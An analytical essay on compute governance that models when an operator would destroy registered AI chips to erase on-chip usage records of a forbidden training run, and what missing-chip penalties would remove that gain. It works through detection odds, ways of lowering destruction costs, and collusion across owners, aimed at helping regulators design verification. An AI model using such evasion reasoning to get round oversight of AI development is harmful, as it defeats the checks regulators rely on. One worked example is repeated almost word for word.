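# The Economics of Destroying AI Chips to Hide an Unauthorized Training Run

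## Usage records on AI chips and why an operator might destroy the chips

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government that wants to know who is building very powerful models can count the chips, find out what work they did, and limit the computation used for any one model. Several proposals for checking compliance with such limits rely on usage records, which show what work a chip did. An operator (the company or state that owns or runs the chips) that has broken a limit could destroy the chips along with the records. The operator's incentive to do so depends on how much the chips would still have earned, how much the forbidden model is worth, and the penalty for missing chips.

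An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, over thousands or millions of small steps. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator, as 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip about 317 years. About 1,300 chips could finish it in three months if they all ran constantly at full speed, which real clusters do not manage. Large models also need many chips because their weights do not fit on one. Developers split the weights into shards, put one shard on each chip, and link the chips with very fast connections. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues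 (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as typical at the frontier.

Some governments have already based rules on these totals. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as high-impact, and its developer has extra duties. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Verification is weak. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures developers report themselves.

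A verifier (the regulator or treaty body that checks how the chips are used) could do better with compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) call it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier tests the register, for instance by re-running parts of the declared work, and then checks whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s and the verifier looks at three months. The chips could have done about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the operator can account for 95% of it, the remainder is about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. This conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence for the 95%.

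### Shavit's proposal

Shavit proposed a three-step design for getting that evidence. It is meant to assure governments that nobody has used a large number of chips for a forbidden run, without making developers hand over their models or data.

The chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the shard of model weights in memory to the operator's own storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that in practice only those exact data could produce, which serves as a fingerprint of the model the chip was helping to train. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a hash about every ten days.

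At the data centre, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run that records the data in order, the settings, and the weights at intervals. For each hash the verifier finds, the operator must supply a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The verifier re-runs short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust and checks that the results roughly agree. This check is the least finished part of the scheme. Shavit knew of no method for it that was both efficient and provably hard to fool, and listed it as an open problem.

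The last step uses a chip registry, which lists every covered chip and its owner. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, so Shavit thinks it is feasible to track each chip from the factory. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips from the registry, matching their serial numbers, reading the stored hashes, and looking for signs of interference with the logging. One hash from one chip is enough to expose a run, so the sample can be small. By Shavit's formula, about 770 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a run well above 10²⁵ FLOP.

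### What exists today

Shavit offered this as a high-level design, and progress on the hardware has been slow. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations for a regulator, among those that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before such chips would be widespread. H100s already contain counters for operations and memory traffic, but these are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

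The closest thing on the market to a usage record for verifiers is Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA service that streams data on the use, temperature and faults of data-centre chips to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA now offers it free to all its data-centre customers. So getting some usage data off a chip as it works is not very difficult technically. But the service is not the kind of record a verifier would need. NVIDIA's announcement described it as opt-in software that the customer installs and manages, and added that NVIDIA's chips contain no hardware tracking.

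The Chip Security Act, a US bill still pending in November 2026, would require location checks on advanced chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists periodic on-site audits or inventories among several acceptable methods. Such an inventory could reveal that a chip was missing, but not what the chip had computed.

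### The missing chip

Every inspection in Shavit's design requires an intact chip. Destroying a chip makes its memory unreadable, so any record it held of a hidden run (one that breaks a rule and that the operator hides from the verifier) is lost.

Shavit addresses this in one footnote. If a large number of chips belonging to the same owner are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, which Shavit calls a rare scenario, the verifier or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying to evade oversight. The footnote does not specify what counts as a large number, what the penalty would be, or what happens if the investigators cannot tell, which is the outcome an operator would destroy the chips to achieve. Somewhat oddly, the same paper is stricter about unfinished chips. If wafers or dies disappear between the factory and the buyer, Shavit would hold the most recent holder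 responsible without requiring evidence of a motive.

An operator can't avoid suspicion by refusing an inspection, because Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do. The loss of a chip is harder to judge, because the operator can claim to be willing but unable to produce it, and some losses are accidental.

Two of Shavit's remarks suggest that some operators might destroy expensive chips to hide a training run. First, Shavit models the cheater as a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, and allows that it might pay double the computing cost of a run to keep the run hidden. Destroying chips is another way to spend money on concealment. Second, Shavit notes that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. An operator who destroys the training chips can therefore still use the model.

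### Where the record is stored

How much an operator can hide by destroying chips depends heavily on where the hashes are stored, which Shavit leaves open. The firmware can write each hash to permanent memory on the chip, which suits a secure data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.

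If the hash is stored only on the chip, destroying the chip destroys the hash. The operator may still have a full copy of the weights in storage, but that is of little use to a verifier who doesn't have the hash and so does not know what to ask for.

If the chips send their records to a server, destroying them later does not erase those records. A three-month run on 1,300 chips, with each chip sending one hash every ten days, would have left the verifier with about 11,700 hashes by the time it ended. The operator must provide a transcript for each hash and cannot blame a missing one on the destroyed chips, because the transcripts were kept in separate storage. Destroying the chips would therefore hide almost nothing except physical evidence of tampering. Shavit expects that a well-resourced operator with unlimited access to a chip could undermine its reporting, and relies on inspectors to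 find the traces afterwards, which they cannot do if the chip has been destroyed. Sending records to a server thus removes most of the gain from destruction for an ordinary company, but less of it for a capable state.

Other records are kept off the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. The verifier receives the hashes as they are produced, while the operator stores the underlying data and must produce any piece on demand. The paper calculates that 3,200 random demands would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. Destroying accelerators leaves this record intact, and losing the stored data hurts the operator, who can then no longer meet the verifier's demands.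 However, nobody has yet built the device, and it monitors what leaves the building, so it would provide better evidence of whether results got out than of whether the training took place.

People who worked on a hidden training run would still know about it after the chips were destroyed, and destroying thousands of accelerators would probably make some data-centre staff aware of it too. Many people could be involved, since OpenAI publicly credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which depends on features inside the chip. Two use external devices (network taps and sensors for things like power draw), and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues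 are cautious about relying on what people know, because a violator could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group, and AI systems that do more of the engineering will leave fewer people to talk. The external devices give imprecise readings and still need development.

Destruction is therefore most attractive under a regime that keeps its only good evidence on the chip.

### Destroying, damaging and discarding

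So far, "destruction" has referred to several acts that cost the operator very different amounts. An operator who destroys a working chip loses its residual value, meaning what it would still have earned or the price it would have sold for that day. This value is substantial for a recent accelerator, and the loss from destroying thousands of them may be enough to deter the operator.

The operator's loss is harder to estimate when a chip is damaged rather than destroyed. If the chip no longer works, the loss is the same as if it had been destroyed. If the chip still computes and only the record is unreadable, the loss may be small. A rule that penalised only absent chips would not cover this cheaper act, because the operator can still produce the chip and an inspector may be able to match it to the registry. A more useful category is unexplained loss, which covers any registered chip that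 the operator cannot produce or the verifier cannot read, and whose fate nobody has established. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), avoids the difficulty by counting broken chips as working until an official body certifies their destruction.

Discarding chips near the end of their life costs next to nothing, and honest operators do it routinely, so it is the hardest of these acts to tell from innocent conduct. Frequent inspection helps. In Shavit's worked example, the verifier aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, when a chip that was new during the run will still be worth something. If verifiers came only every few years, or if old chips could leave the registry without having their records read, the operator could wait until disposal was cheap. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers follow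 samples of chips until they are destroyed at the end of their life.

### Known cases

This reasoning is not based on an actual incident. Finding out whether an operator has ever destroyed AI chips to hide a training run would take a proper search of news reports and court records. There is some reason to expect that search to find few cases, because where regulators rely on developers' own figures and do not read the chips, destroying them removes a record that nobody was going to inspect. For the same reason, a lack of cases so far would be weak evidence about what operators would do once inspections began.

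## Theory: what destruction costs an operator and what it hides

An operator gains from destroying chips only if it expects to lose less than it would by letting the verifier read them. A simple model is enough to show what this comparison depends on, although some of its terms are hard to quantify.

### The operator's choice

Suppose an operator has finished a hidden run on chips that are in the registry. It can leave the chips alone and hope the verifier misses them, or it can destroy N of them. The other quantities are:

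- V, the value of the run: what the operator gains from the model, net of the cost of running the chips.
- k, the residual value of one chip on the day the operator destroys it.
- F, the run penalty, which the operator pays if the verifier proves the run.
- q(N), the probability that the verifier proves the run after the operator has destroyed N chips. With every chip intact this is q(0).
- L(N), the penalty the operator should expect for the missing chips themselves. It is zero if no rule covers them.

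The expected payoffs are

Leave the chips intact: V − q(0) × F

Destroy N chips: V − kN − q(N) × F − L(N)

and destruction is the better choice when

[q(0) − q(N)] × F > kN + L(N).

V no longer appears because by this stage the operator has the model either way. (If the operator would also lose the model once the run was proven, F should include V.) The value of the run matters earlier, when the operator decides whether to start. An operator that plans to destroy its chips will start only if V exceeds kN + q(N) × F + L(N).

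Measuring everything in units of k avoids assuming a price. Take a run on 20,000 chips with F at 50,000k and no penalty for missing chips. Suppose the verifier is certain to prove the run if the chips survive and certain to fail if they don't. If the operator couldn't destroy the chips, it would start the run only if it was worth more than 50,000k. Because destroying them costs only 20,000k, every run worth between 20,000k and 50,000k also becomes profitable. Raising F further has no effect in this simple case, because the operator never pays it.

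The model assumes that the hidden run used registered chips, which seems reasonable for large runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that even violators who did their preparatory research on secret clusters would prefer monitored ones for large-scale training, because those are major sources of computing power. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The model does not apply to an operator with enough of those chips, because it has no registered chips to destroy.

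### How many chips a verifier must inspect

The value of q(0) depends on how many chips the verifier inspects. Shavit gives a formula for the number needed:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H/aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of Tm days, and p is the probability of success the verifier wants. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H/aT is therefore the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. Dividing it by C, the number of chips the operator owns, gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part.

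The remaining bracket is the chance that a chip recorded at least one snapshot of the model in Tm days. Each chip saves snapshots at random moments, f per day on average, so the chance that it saves none in that time is e^(−f·Tm), and the bracket is one minus this.

The probability that a single inspection exposes the run, h, is the product of the two chances. The probability that n inspections all fail is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms, which is the total number of inspections over the run. Multiplying that total by Tm/T gives the number of inspections per monitoring period.

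One row of Shavit's table covers a projected model that takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An H100 can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips for a year. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 4.03% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day monitoring period, 95% of the participating chips will have saved a snapshot, so h is 3.83%. For a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives 59 inspections a year, or just under five every 30 days. Shavit's table has 60, presumably from rounding up to five.

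The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H operations, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for this row. Shavit treats snapshots from the first H operations as innocent, because the operator could have stopped there, so the formula counts only the snapshots from the second half.

Destroying chips at the end of a run can only affect inspections that are still to come. Shavit's 60 inspections are spread over the year in which the second half takes place, and after eleven monthly rounds the chance that the run has been caught is 88%. Destruction is most useful to an operator where inspections are rare or happen in one batch after the run.

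The operator can also choose how many chips to use. Shavit shows that using fewer chips for longer lowers the verifier's chance of detecting the run by less than 5%, because there are more rounds of inspection, and that using more chips only raises it. The choice has a much larger effect on the cost of destruction. At full speed, 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would implicate about 4,030 chips if the work took a year and 20,000 if it took 74 days. Destroying the chips from the slower run would therefore cost about a fifth as much (ignoring any change in k), though the operator would have to wait longer for its model.

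### Why partial destruction buys little

The verifier is in a much worse position if all 60 inspections come after the destruction. Suppose the operator owns 100,000 chips, 20,000 of them implicated, and the verifier draws at random from the chips that remain. This example assumes that the operator does not know in advance which chips the verifier will draw, and that every surviving implicated chip holds a readable record. The second assumption is nearly true for an untampered chip at Shavit's snapshot rate, because after 74 days of work the chip would have a 99.9% chance of holding at least one snapshot.

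Once the operator has destroyed N implicated chips, 100,000 − N chips remain, of which 80,000 are clean. The verifier fails only if all 60 draws are clean, so

chance of failure = (80,000 ÷ (100,000 − N))⁶⁰.

With nothing destroyed, the verifier's chance of failure is 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1.5 in a million. If the operator destroys 90% of the implicated chips, 2,000 are left among 82,000, and the chance of detection falls to 77%. If the operator destroys 99%, 200 are left among 80,200, and the chance of detection falls to 14%. These figures ignore the small correction for not drawing the same chip twice.

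Destroying the first 18,000 chips lowers the chance of detection by 23 percentage points, and destroying the last 2,000 lowers it by 77. Each extra chip destroyed lowers the chance by more than the one before, but still costs the operator k. Without a penalty that rises faster than the number of missing chips, the best choice in this model is always to destroy either none or all of the implicated chips. An operator that destroys half of them loses 10,000k and still faces a 99.9% chance of detection.

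The verifier can also respond by inspecting more chips. Against 200 surviving chips, about 920 inspections, or just over 1% of the remaining stock, would restore a 90% chance of success. Against 20 survivors, it would take about 9,200.

### Missing chips in the registry

These figures are too favorable to the operator if the verifier draws from the registry instead of from the surviving chips. The registry's 100,000 entries still include the destroyed chips. If 19,800 chips are gone, about 12 of the 60 entries drawn will be for chips that the operator cannot produce. The chance of drawing no missing chip is about two in a million.

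| Implicated chips destroyed | Operator's loss | Chance of finding a record, drawing from surviving chips | Chance of finding a record, drawing from the registry | Missing chips expected among 60 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 |
| 10,000 (50%) | 10,000k | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 18,000 (90%) | 18,000k | 77% | 70% | 11 |
| 19,800 (99%) | 19,800k | 14% | 11% | 12 |
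| 20,000 (100%) | 20,000k | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The verifier is slightly less likely to find a record when it uses the registry, because some of its draws go to chips that no longer exist, but those draws reveal the loss. Destroying chips therefore lets the operator avoid near-certain proof of a training run, but the verifier can then almost certainly prove that chips are missing.

The cost to the operator of destroying chips depends on whether the verifier notices the loss, whether it concludes that the loss was deliberate, and whether it can prove that the unauthorized run took place. The probabilities of these three outcomes can be very different.

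A verifier could easily notice that chips were missing. Finding 12 missing from a sample of 60 would suggest that between 10% and 30% of the stock had gone, and the verifier could then count everything. Scher and Thiergart list such a count, checked against each chip's unique identifier, among the measures inspectors could take at a data centre. An honest operator would already have reported the loss, since Shavit's registry has to be updated when chips are damaged. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a hypothetical treaty under which data-centre chips may only be in production sites, data centres, storage, elimination facilities or time-limited transit between them. The operator would have to account for any chip it could not show to be in one of those places, whatever the chip had computed.

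It is harder to tell whether a loss was deliberate. If 5% of chips failed independently each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 5,000 a year, give or take 140, so independent failures could not explain the loss of a fifth of the stock. But chips in the same building are exposed to the same accidents, so an honest operator could lose thousands at once. The verifier would then have a single event to explain, and failure statistics wouldn't show whether it was deliberate.

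This doubt lowers the operator's expected fine if the rule punishes only deliberate destruction. L(N) is then the fine multiplied by the chance that the verifier notices the loss and by the chance that it establishes intent. If the chance of establishing intent is 30%, the operator expects to pay at most 30% of the fine. A charge on every unexplained loss would not require proof of intent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats smuggled chips much as Shavit treats missing wafers, and assigns responsibility to the last recorded holder.

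Even a finding of intent would not prove that an unauthorized training run took place. For example, an operator might report chips as destroyed because it had secretly sold them, which is a different offence. The verifier would need other evidence that the chips had trained a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues suggest that, while the evidence is ambiguous, a verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more intensively, demand more intrusive access, or have some or all of the operator's clusters switched off during the investigation. They also suggest that it could impose part of a penalty, so that an operator can't build up a large violation out of several doubtful ones. Some of these steps are expensive for the operator even if the investigation finds nothing. For example, a pause would stop the operator from earning revenue on its other 80,000 chips, and L(N)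 should include that loss.

### Evidence that outlasts the chips

A training run leaves traces outside the chips. Let r be the chance that these traces alone are enough to prove the run. However many chips the operator destroys, q(N) cannot fall below r. If the chips held the only evidence, r would be zero, and destroying every implicated chip would bring q(N) down to zero.

Staff are probably the most important source. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about undeclared work on a known cluster: the researchers and engineers who did it, the officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the cluster. A technician who knows of no violation might still remember that the cluster was busy in a month for which the operator declared little work. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the verifier secures, with all visits the same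 length so that whistleblowers do not stand out.

A run is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. The 1% is invented, and colleagues who have been vetted together and fear the same employer will not decide independently, so the true figures could be much lower.

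Power readings can also survive a chip's destruction if they leave the chip as they are taken and the operator cannot alter them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings such as power draw, temperature and utilisation from 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. A flag from this classifier is good evidence that training took place, but it does not show which model the operator trained, and most training is legal.

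The verifier would therefore have to compare the readings with the work the operator declared. This comparison is imprecise, partly because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work. Work totalling 1.47 million chip-days is only 4% of what 100,000 chips can supply in a year, which might fall within the margin of error. But if 20,000 of those chips did the work in 74 days, it took up 20% of capacity during that time and would be much harder to overlook. Verifiers who rely on power readings should probably check them over weeks or months instead of annually.

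Purchase records and satellite images help mostly by making it hard for an operator to deny that it had the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They also put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so a single site with 20,000 would be well above it. This evidence reveals almost nothing about what the chips computed, so it raises the chance that the verifier notices a loss by more than it raises r.

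Finally, the operator has to keep and use the model to gain anything from the run. Baker and colleagues note that public information might reveal a forbidden model through its economic, scientific or military effects. The more widely an operator uses the model, the more such evidence it creates, so V and r tend to rise together. The link is weak, because an operator could keep the model in-house, for instance to speed up its own AI research, and outsiders would struggle to tell the results from ordinary progress.

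As an illustration, suppose that after the chips are gone, each of the five layers that Baker and colleagues place outside the chip still has an independent 10% chance of proving that the run happened. r would then be about 41%. If the three layers that rely on people always succeed or fail together, r would be about 27%.

Even a modest r changes the operator's decision. In the earlier example, with F at 50,000k, the operator would start any run worth more than 20,000k. If r is 41%, it expects to lose 20,000k in chips and another 20,500k in penalties, so the run has to be worth more than 40,500k. Raising F also becomes useful again, because the operator now has a real chance of paying it. And r is likely to grow with the size of the loss, since 20,000 missing chips would give a verifier reason to interview staff and check old power readings.

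### What the model leaves out

Several operators could collude by each contributing a small part of their chips to one run. If ten owners of 100,000 chips contributed 2,000 each, 60 inspections of a single owner would have a 70% chance of finding a record, even if no chips were destroyed. Each owner's losses would also be smaller and easier to mistake for ordinary breakdowns. Shavit worries about this mainly in the international case, where a government might force several firms to take part. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips. If that stock were ten million chips, detecting the run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6,000 inspections a year instead of 60. A verifier would also have to add up missing chips across owners. The drawback of collusion for the operators is that more people know about the run.

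*Attitudes to risk.* In the model, a 10% chance of losing 100 is equivalent to a certain loss of 10. A company that could go bankrupt from losing F is unlikely to treat the two as equal. Where inspections are rare, destroying chips resembles buying insurance, and a cautious operator might pay more for it than the model predicts. Where inspections would almost certainly expose the run, a cautious operator would lean towards leaving the chips intact, because that means a known loss of F, while destroying them risks losing the chips and paying F as well. A state may not weigh the choice in money at all.

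*Repeated play.* Most operators expect to deal with the verifier for years. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same sampling arithmetic to let customers audit companies that fine-tune and run AI models for them, and argues that a single detection destroys trust permanently, which is a powerful deterrent. For an AI operator, losing future business or access to new chips would add to F. A verifier might also accept one large accident as an excuse, but would be less likely to accept a second from the same operator.

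The model fixes the number of inspections, but a real verifier has a budget and may change its mind about how many to carry out. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a result by Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice: at equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. Suppose an inspection costs the verifier 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 to it. Inspecting is worthwhile only if operators violate the rule more than 5% of the time, so violations settle at about 5%. Doubling the penalty leaves that threshold unchanged, but half as many inspections are now enough to keep violations from rising, so the verifier cuts back. Fixing the number of inspections in advance avoids this problem, as long as the verifier carries them out.

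## Theory: how large a penalty removes the gain

A regulator can try to make a hidden run unprofitable by raising the penalty for the run or by charging for each missing chip. The charge works much better against an operator that can destroy the evidence, but honest operators whose chips break must also pay it.

### Becker's rule

The standard theory comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is

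p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the chance of conviction, and U turns money into satisfaction. For an offender who is neutral about risk, U drops out and the offence pays whenever Y is greater than p × f. For a hidden run, this means that the run penalty F must exceed V/p.

In this version the offender keeps the income even if convicted. That fits an operator who has copied the model's weights somewhere the verifier can't reach. If the operator would also lose the model once the run is proven, it gains V only by escaping conviction, and F must exceed V(1 − p)/p instead of V/p. The two thresholds differ by V. This hardly matters when p is 10%, because they are 10V and 9V, but when p is 90% they are 0.11V and 1.11V, a tenfold difference.

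*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the second form. Its system checks companies that fine-tune AI models for customers by re-running a random sample of the training steps. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, a 23% chance of catching at least one of five, and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. The potential loss needed to deter the company from cheating is 19, 3.38 and 1.45 times its potential gain, respectively. These ratios come from the formula, and the experiments did not test whether losses of this size deter cheating.

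If only the product of p and F matters, as Becker's rule holds, a regulator can halve its inspections, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. Becker saw obstacles to taking this to the extreme. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

Another obstacle is that offenders can change p. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a company that trains its own AI on the answers of a rival's. The chance of detection rises with the amount copied and is above zero even for the smallest amount, so some finite penalty always stops the copying completely. In one special case, part of the paper's bound on that penalty is the most the copier could earn divided by the chance of detection at the smallest amount, which is V/p again.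 But the copier in this model can lower its risk only by copying less, while an operator that destroys its chips lowers its risk and keeps the whole product of the run. If p falls to zero, no finite run penalty removes the gain.

### A charge for each missing chip

Suppose the operator destroys all N chips that took part in the run, and that proof of the run would cost it the model. Let p₁ be the remaining chance that the verifier proves the run. On each chip the operator loses the residual value k and pays a missing-chip penalty m. The run does not pay if

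(1 − p₁)V ≤ p₁F + N(k + m)

and solving for m gives

m ≥ [(1 − p₁)V − p₁F] ÷ N − k.

If the right-hand side is negative, losing the chips is enough to deter the operator, and m can be zero. If the operator would keep the model even after the violation is proven, V replaces (1 − p₁)V.

In this example, V = $5 billion, F = $5 billion, p₁ = 10% and k = $40,000, all assumed values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The operator expects to keep $4.5 billion of value and pay $0.5 billion in run penalties. The lost chips and the missing-chip penalty must cancel the remaining $4 billion to remove the gain.

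| Chips destroyed | Residual value lost | Penalty per chip if proof costs the operator the model | Penalty per chip if the operator keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 million | $1.96 million | $2.21 million |
| 20,000 | $800 million | $160,000 | $185,000 |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 0 | $5,000 |

The missing-chip penalty for the 20,000 chips totals $3.2 billion. Without it, the regulator would have to raise F from $5 billion to $37 billion to get the same result in the middle case, because the operator has only a 10% chance of paying F.

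The required penalty per chip varies so much because the operator chooses how many chips to use, and the value of the run does not depend on that number. The run in the earlier example could use 20,000 chips or, if it took a year, about 4,000. If the regulator sets m at $160,000 with the faster run in mind, an operator that chooses the slower run loses $800 million on its chips and still expects a profit of $3.2 billion, minus any loss from the delay. Deterring the slower run requires a penalty of $960,000 per chip. A regulator that wants a single figure should therefore base it on the smallest number of chips that could finish a forbidden run in the time an operator would be willing to wait.

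The penalty, m, should also rise as chips age, because deterrence depends on the sum of the chip's value and the penalty, k + m, which is $200,000 in the middle case. When the chip's value has fallen to $10,000, the penalty has to be $190,000. A rule that set the penalty at a fixed total minus the chip's market price on the day of the loss would make this adjustment automatically.

The formula assumes that the verifier notices every missing chip, which is nearly true for large losses but not for small ones. If 2,000 chips out of 100,000 are gone, 60 random draws from the registry have a 30% chance of including none of them, and m would have to rise from $1.96 million to about $2.8 million to compensate. Occasionally counting all the chips is probably a better solution than raising m.

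### How a higher run penalty can backfire

A higher run penalty F discourages some operators from starting, but it gives those who start anyway more reason to hide the run. If destroying the chips cuts the chance of proof from 100% to 10%, it saves the operator $4.5 billion in expected penalties when F is $5 billion and $9 billion when F is $10 billion. The chips cost the same in both cases. Economists call this kind of spending detection avoidance, and they disagree about how much regulators should adjust penalties to account for it.

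*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) qualifies Becker's case for very large fines. What offenders spend on avoidance is a loss to society, so the best fine may be below the highest possible one. A fine moves money from the operator to the state, whereas nobody can use an accelerator that was destroyed to avoid the fine.

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, agrees with Malik but thinks the problem extends to penalties for the cover-up itself. A penalty on any activity encourages those who still engage in it to hide it, so punishing cover-ups encourages people to hide those too. Sanchirico recounts how the bank Morgan Stanley, ordered to produce emails in a fraud suit, stonewalled, and then stonewalled again over documents about the stonewalling. Even punishing every level of cover-up equally doesn't help. In Sanchirico's example, an offender spends $1,000 on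 hiding a cover-up, which lowers the chance of a penalty for the original cover-up by two percentage points and raises the chance of one for the new cover-up by one point. If the fine for both rises from $400,000 to $1 million, the expected saving on the first fine grows by $12,000, while the expected cost of the second grows by only $6,000.

Sanchirico concedes that punishing cover-ups still helps to deter the original offence, because it makes the whole plan less worthwhile. To reduce cover-ups themselves, though, Sanchirico would rather redesign investigations so that efforts at concealment achieve less.

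This is a serious objection to punishing operators for deliberately destroying chips, since such a punishment gives them a reason to disguise their intentions. The objection is weaker against the missing-chip penalty, which is due for every unexplained loss. The registry already lists each chip, whereas an operator can shred a document without anyone knowing it existed. The objection becomes serious again if the rule exempts innocent losses, because the operator then saves m on every chip that passes as an innocent loss.

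*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that more punishment or enforcement may increase crime when offenders can respond with avoidance. As an invented example, suppose an operator could do two hidden runs on the same 20,000 chips, one worth $1 billion and the other $300 million, and would keep the gains even if caught. If it leaves the chips intact, the verifier has a 20% chance of proving each run. If it destroys them, at a cost of $800 million, the verifier can't prove either. With a fine of $2 billion per proven run, the operator does best by doing only the first run and keeping the chips, for an expected gain of $600 million. Raising the fine to $3 billion cuts that gain to $400 million, so the operator does better by doing both runs and destroying the chips, for a gain of $500 million.

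With a run penalty of $2 billion, the operator does best by carrying out only the first run and keeping the chips intact, for an expected profit of $600 million. If the penalty rises to $3 billion, that plan yields $400 million, while carrying out both runs and destroying the chips yields $500 million. The higher penalty leads to an extra run because the operator pays to destroy the chips only once, however many runs that hides. A penalty of $10,000 per missing chip would cut the profit from the second plan to $300 million, making the first plan more profitable again.

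Sanchirico seems to contradict this, arguing that a rational offender has already chosen the best level of avoidance, so adjusting it can't cancel out an increase in the penalty, and the offence becomes less attractive. In the example, the operator's profit does fall, from $600 million to $500 million, but the number of violations still goes up. Sanchirico considers whether offending is profitable, while Nussim and Tabbach also consider how many violations an offender commits.

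A separate dispute is whether fines should be as high as possible. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's model and finds that the maximum fine is still best if offenders' avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* (2010) argues that avoidance can be useful, because its cost punishes offenders without the state paying for a prison. On this view, Malik's case against maximum sanctions holds for fines but not for imprisonment.

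These papers mostly evaluate policies by their total cost to society. Someone enforcing a limit on dangerous training runs would care much more about preventing the run, and might accept a lot of wasted hardware to do so. For that purpose, the main lesson is that raising F without also charging for missing chips is risky.

### Honest breakdowns

Suppose that 1% of an operator's 100,000 chips fail each year in a way that leaves their records unreadable. With a penalty of $160,000 per failed chip, an honest operator would owe $160 million a year, or 4% of the value of all its chips. With the $1.96 million penalty needed to deter a run on 2,000 chips, it would owe almost half of their value every year.

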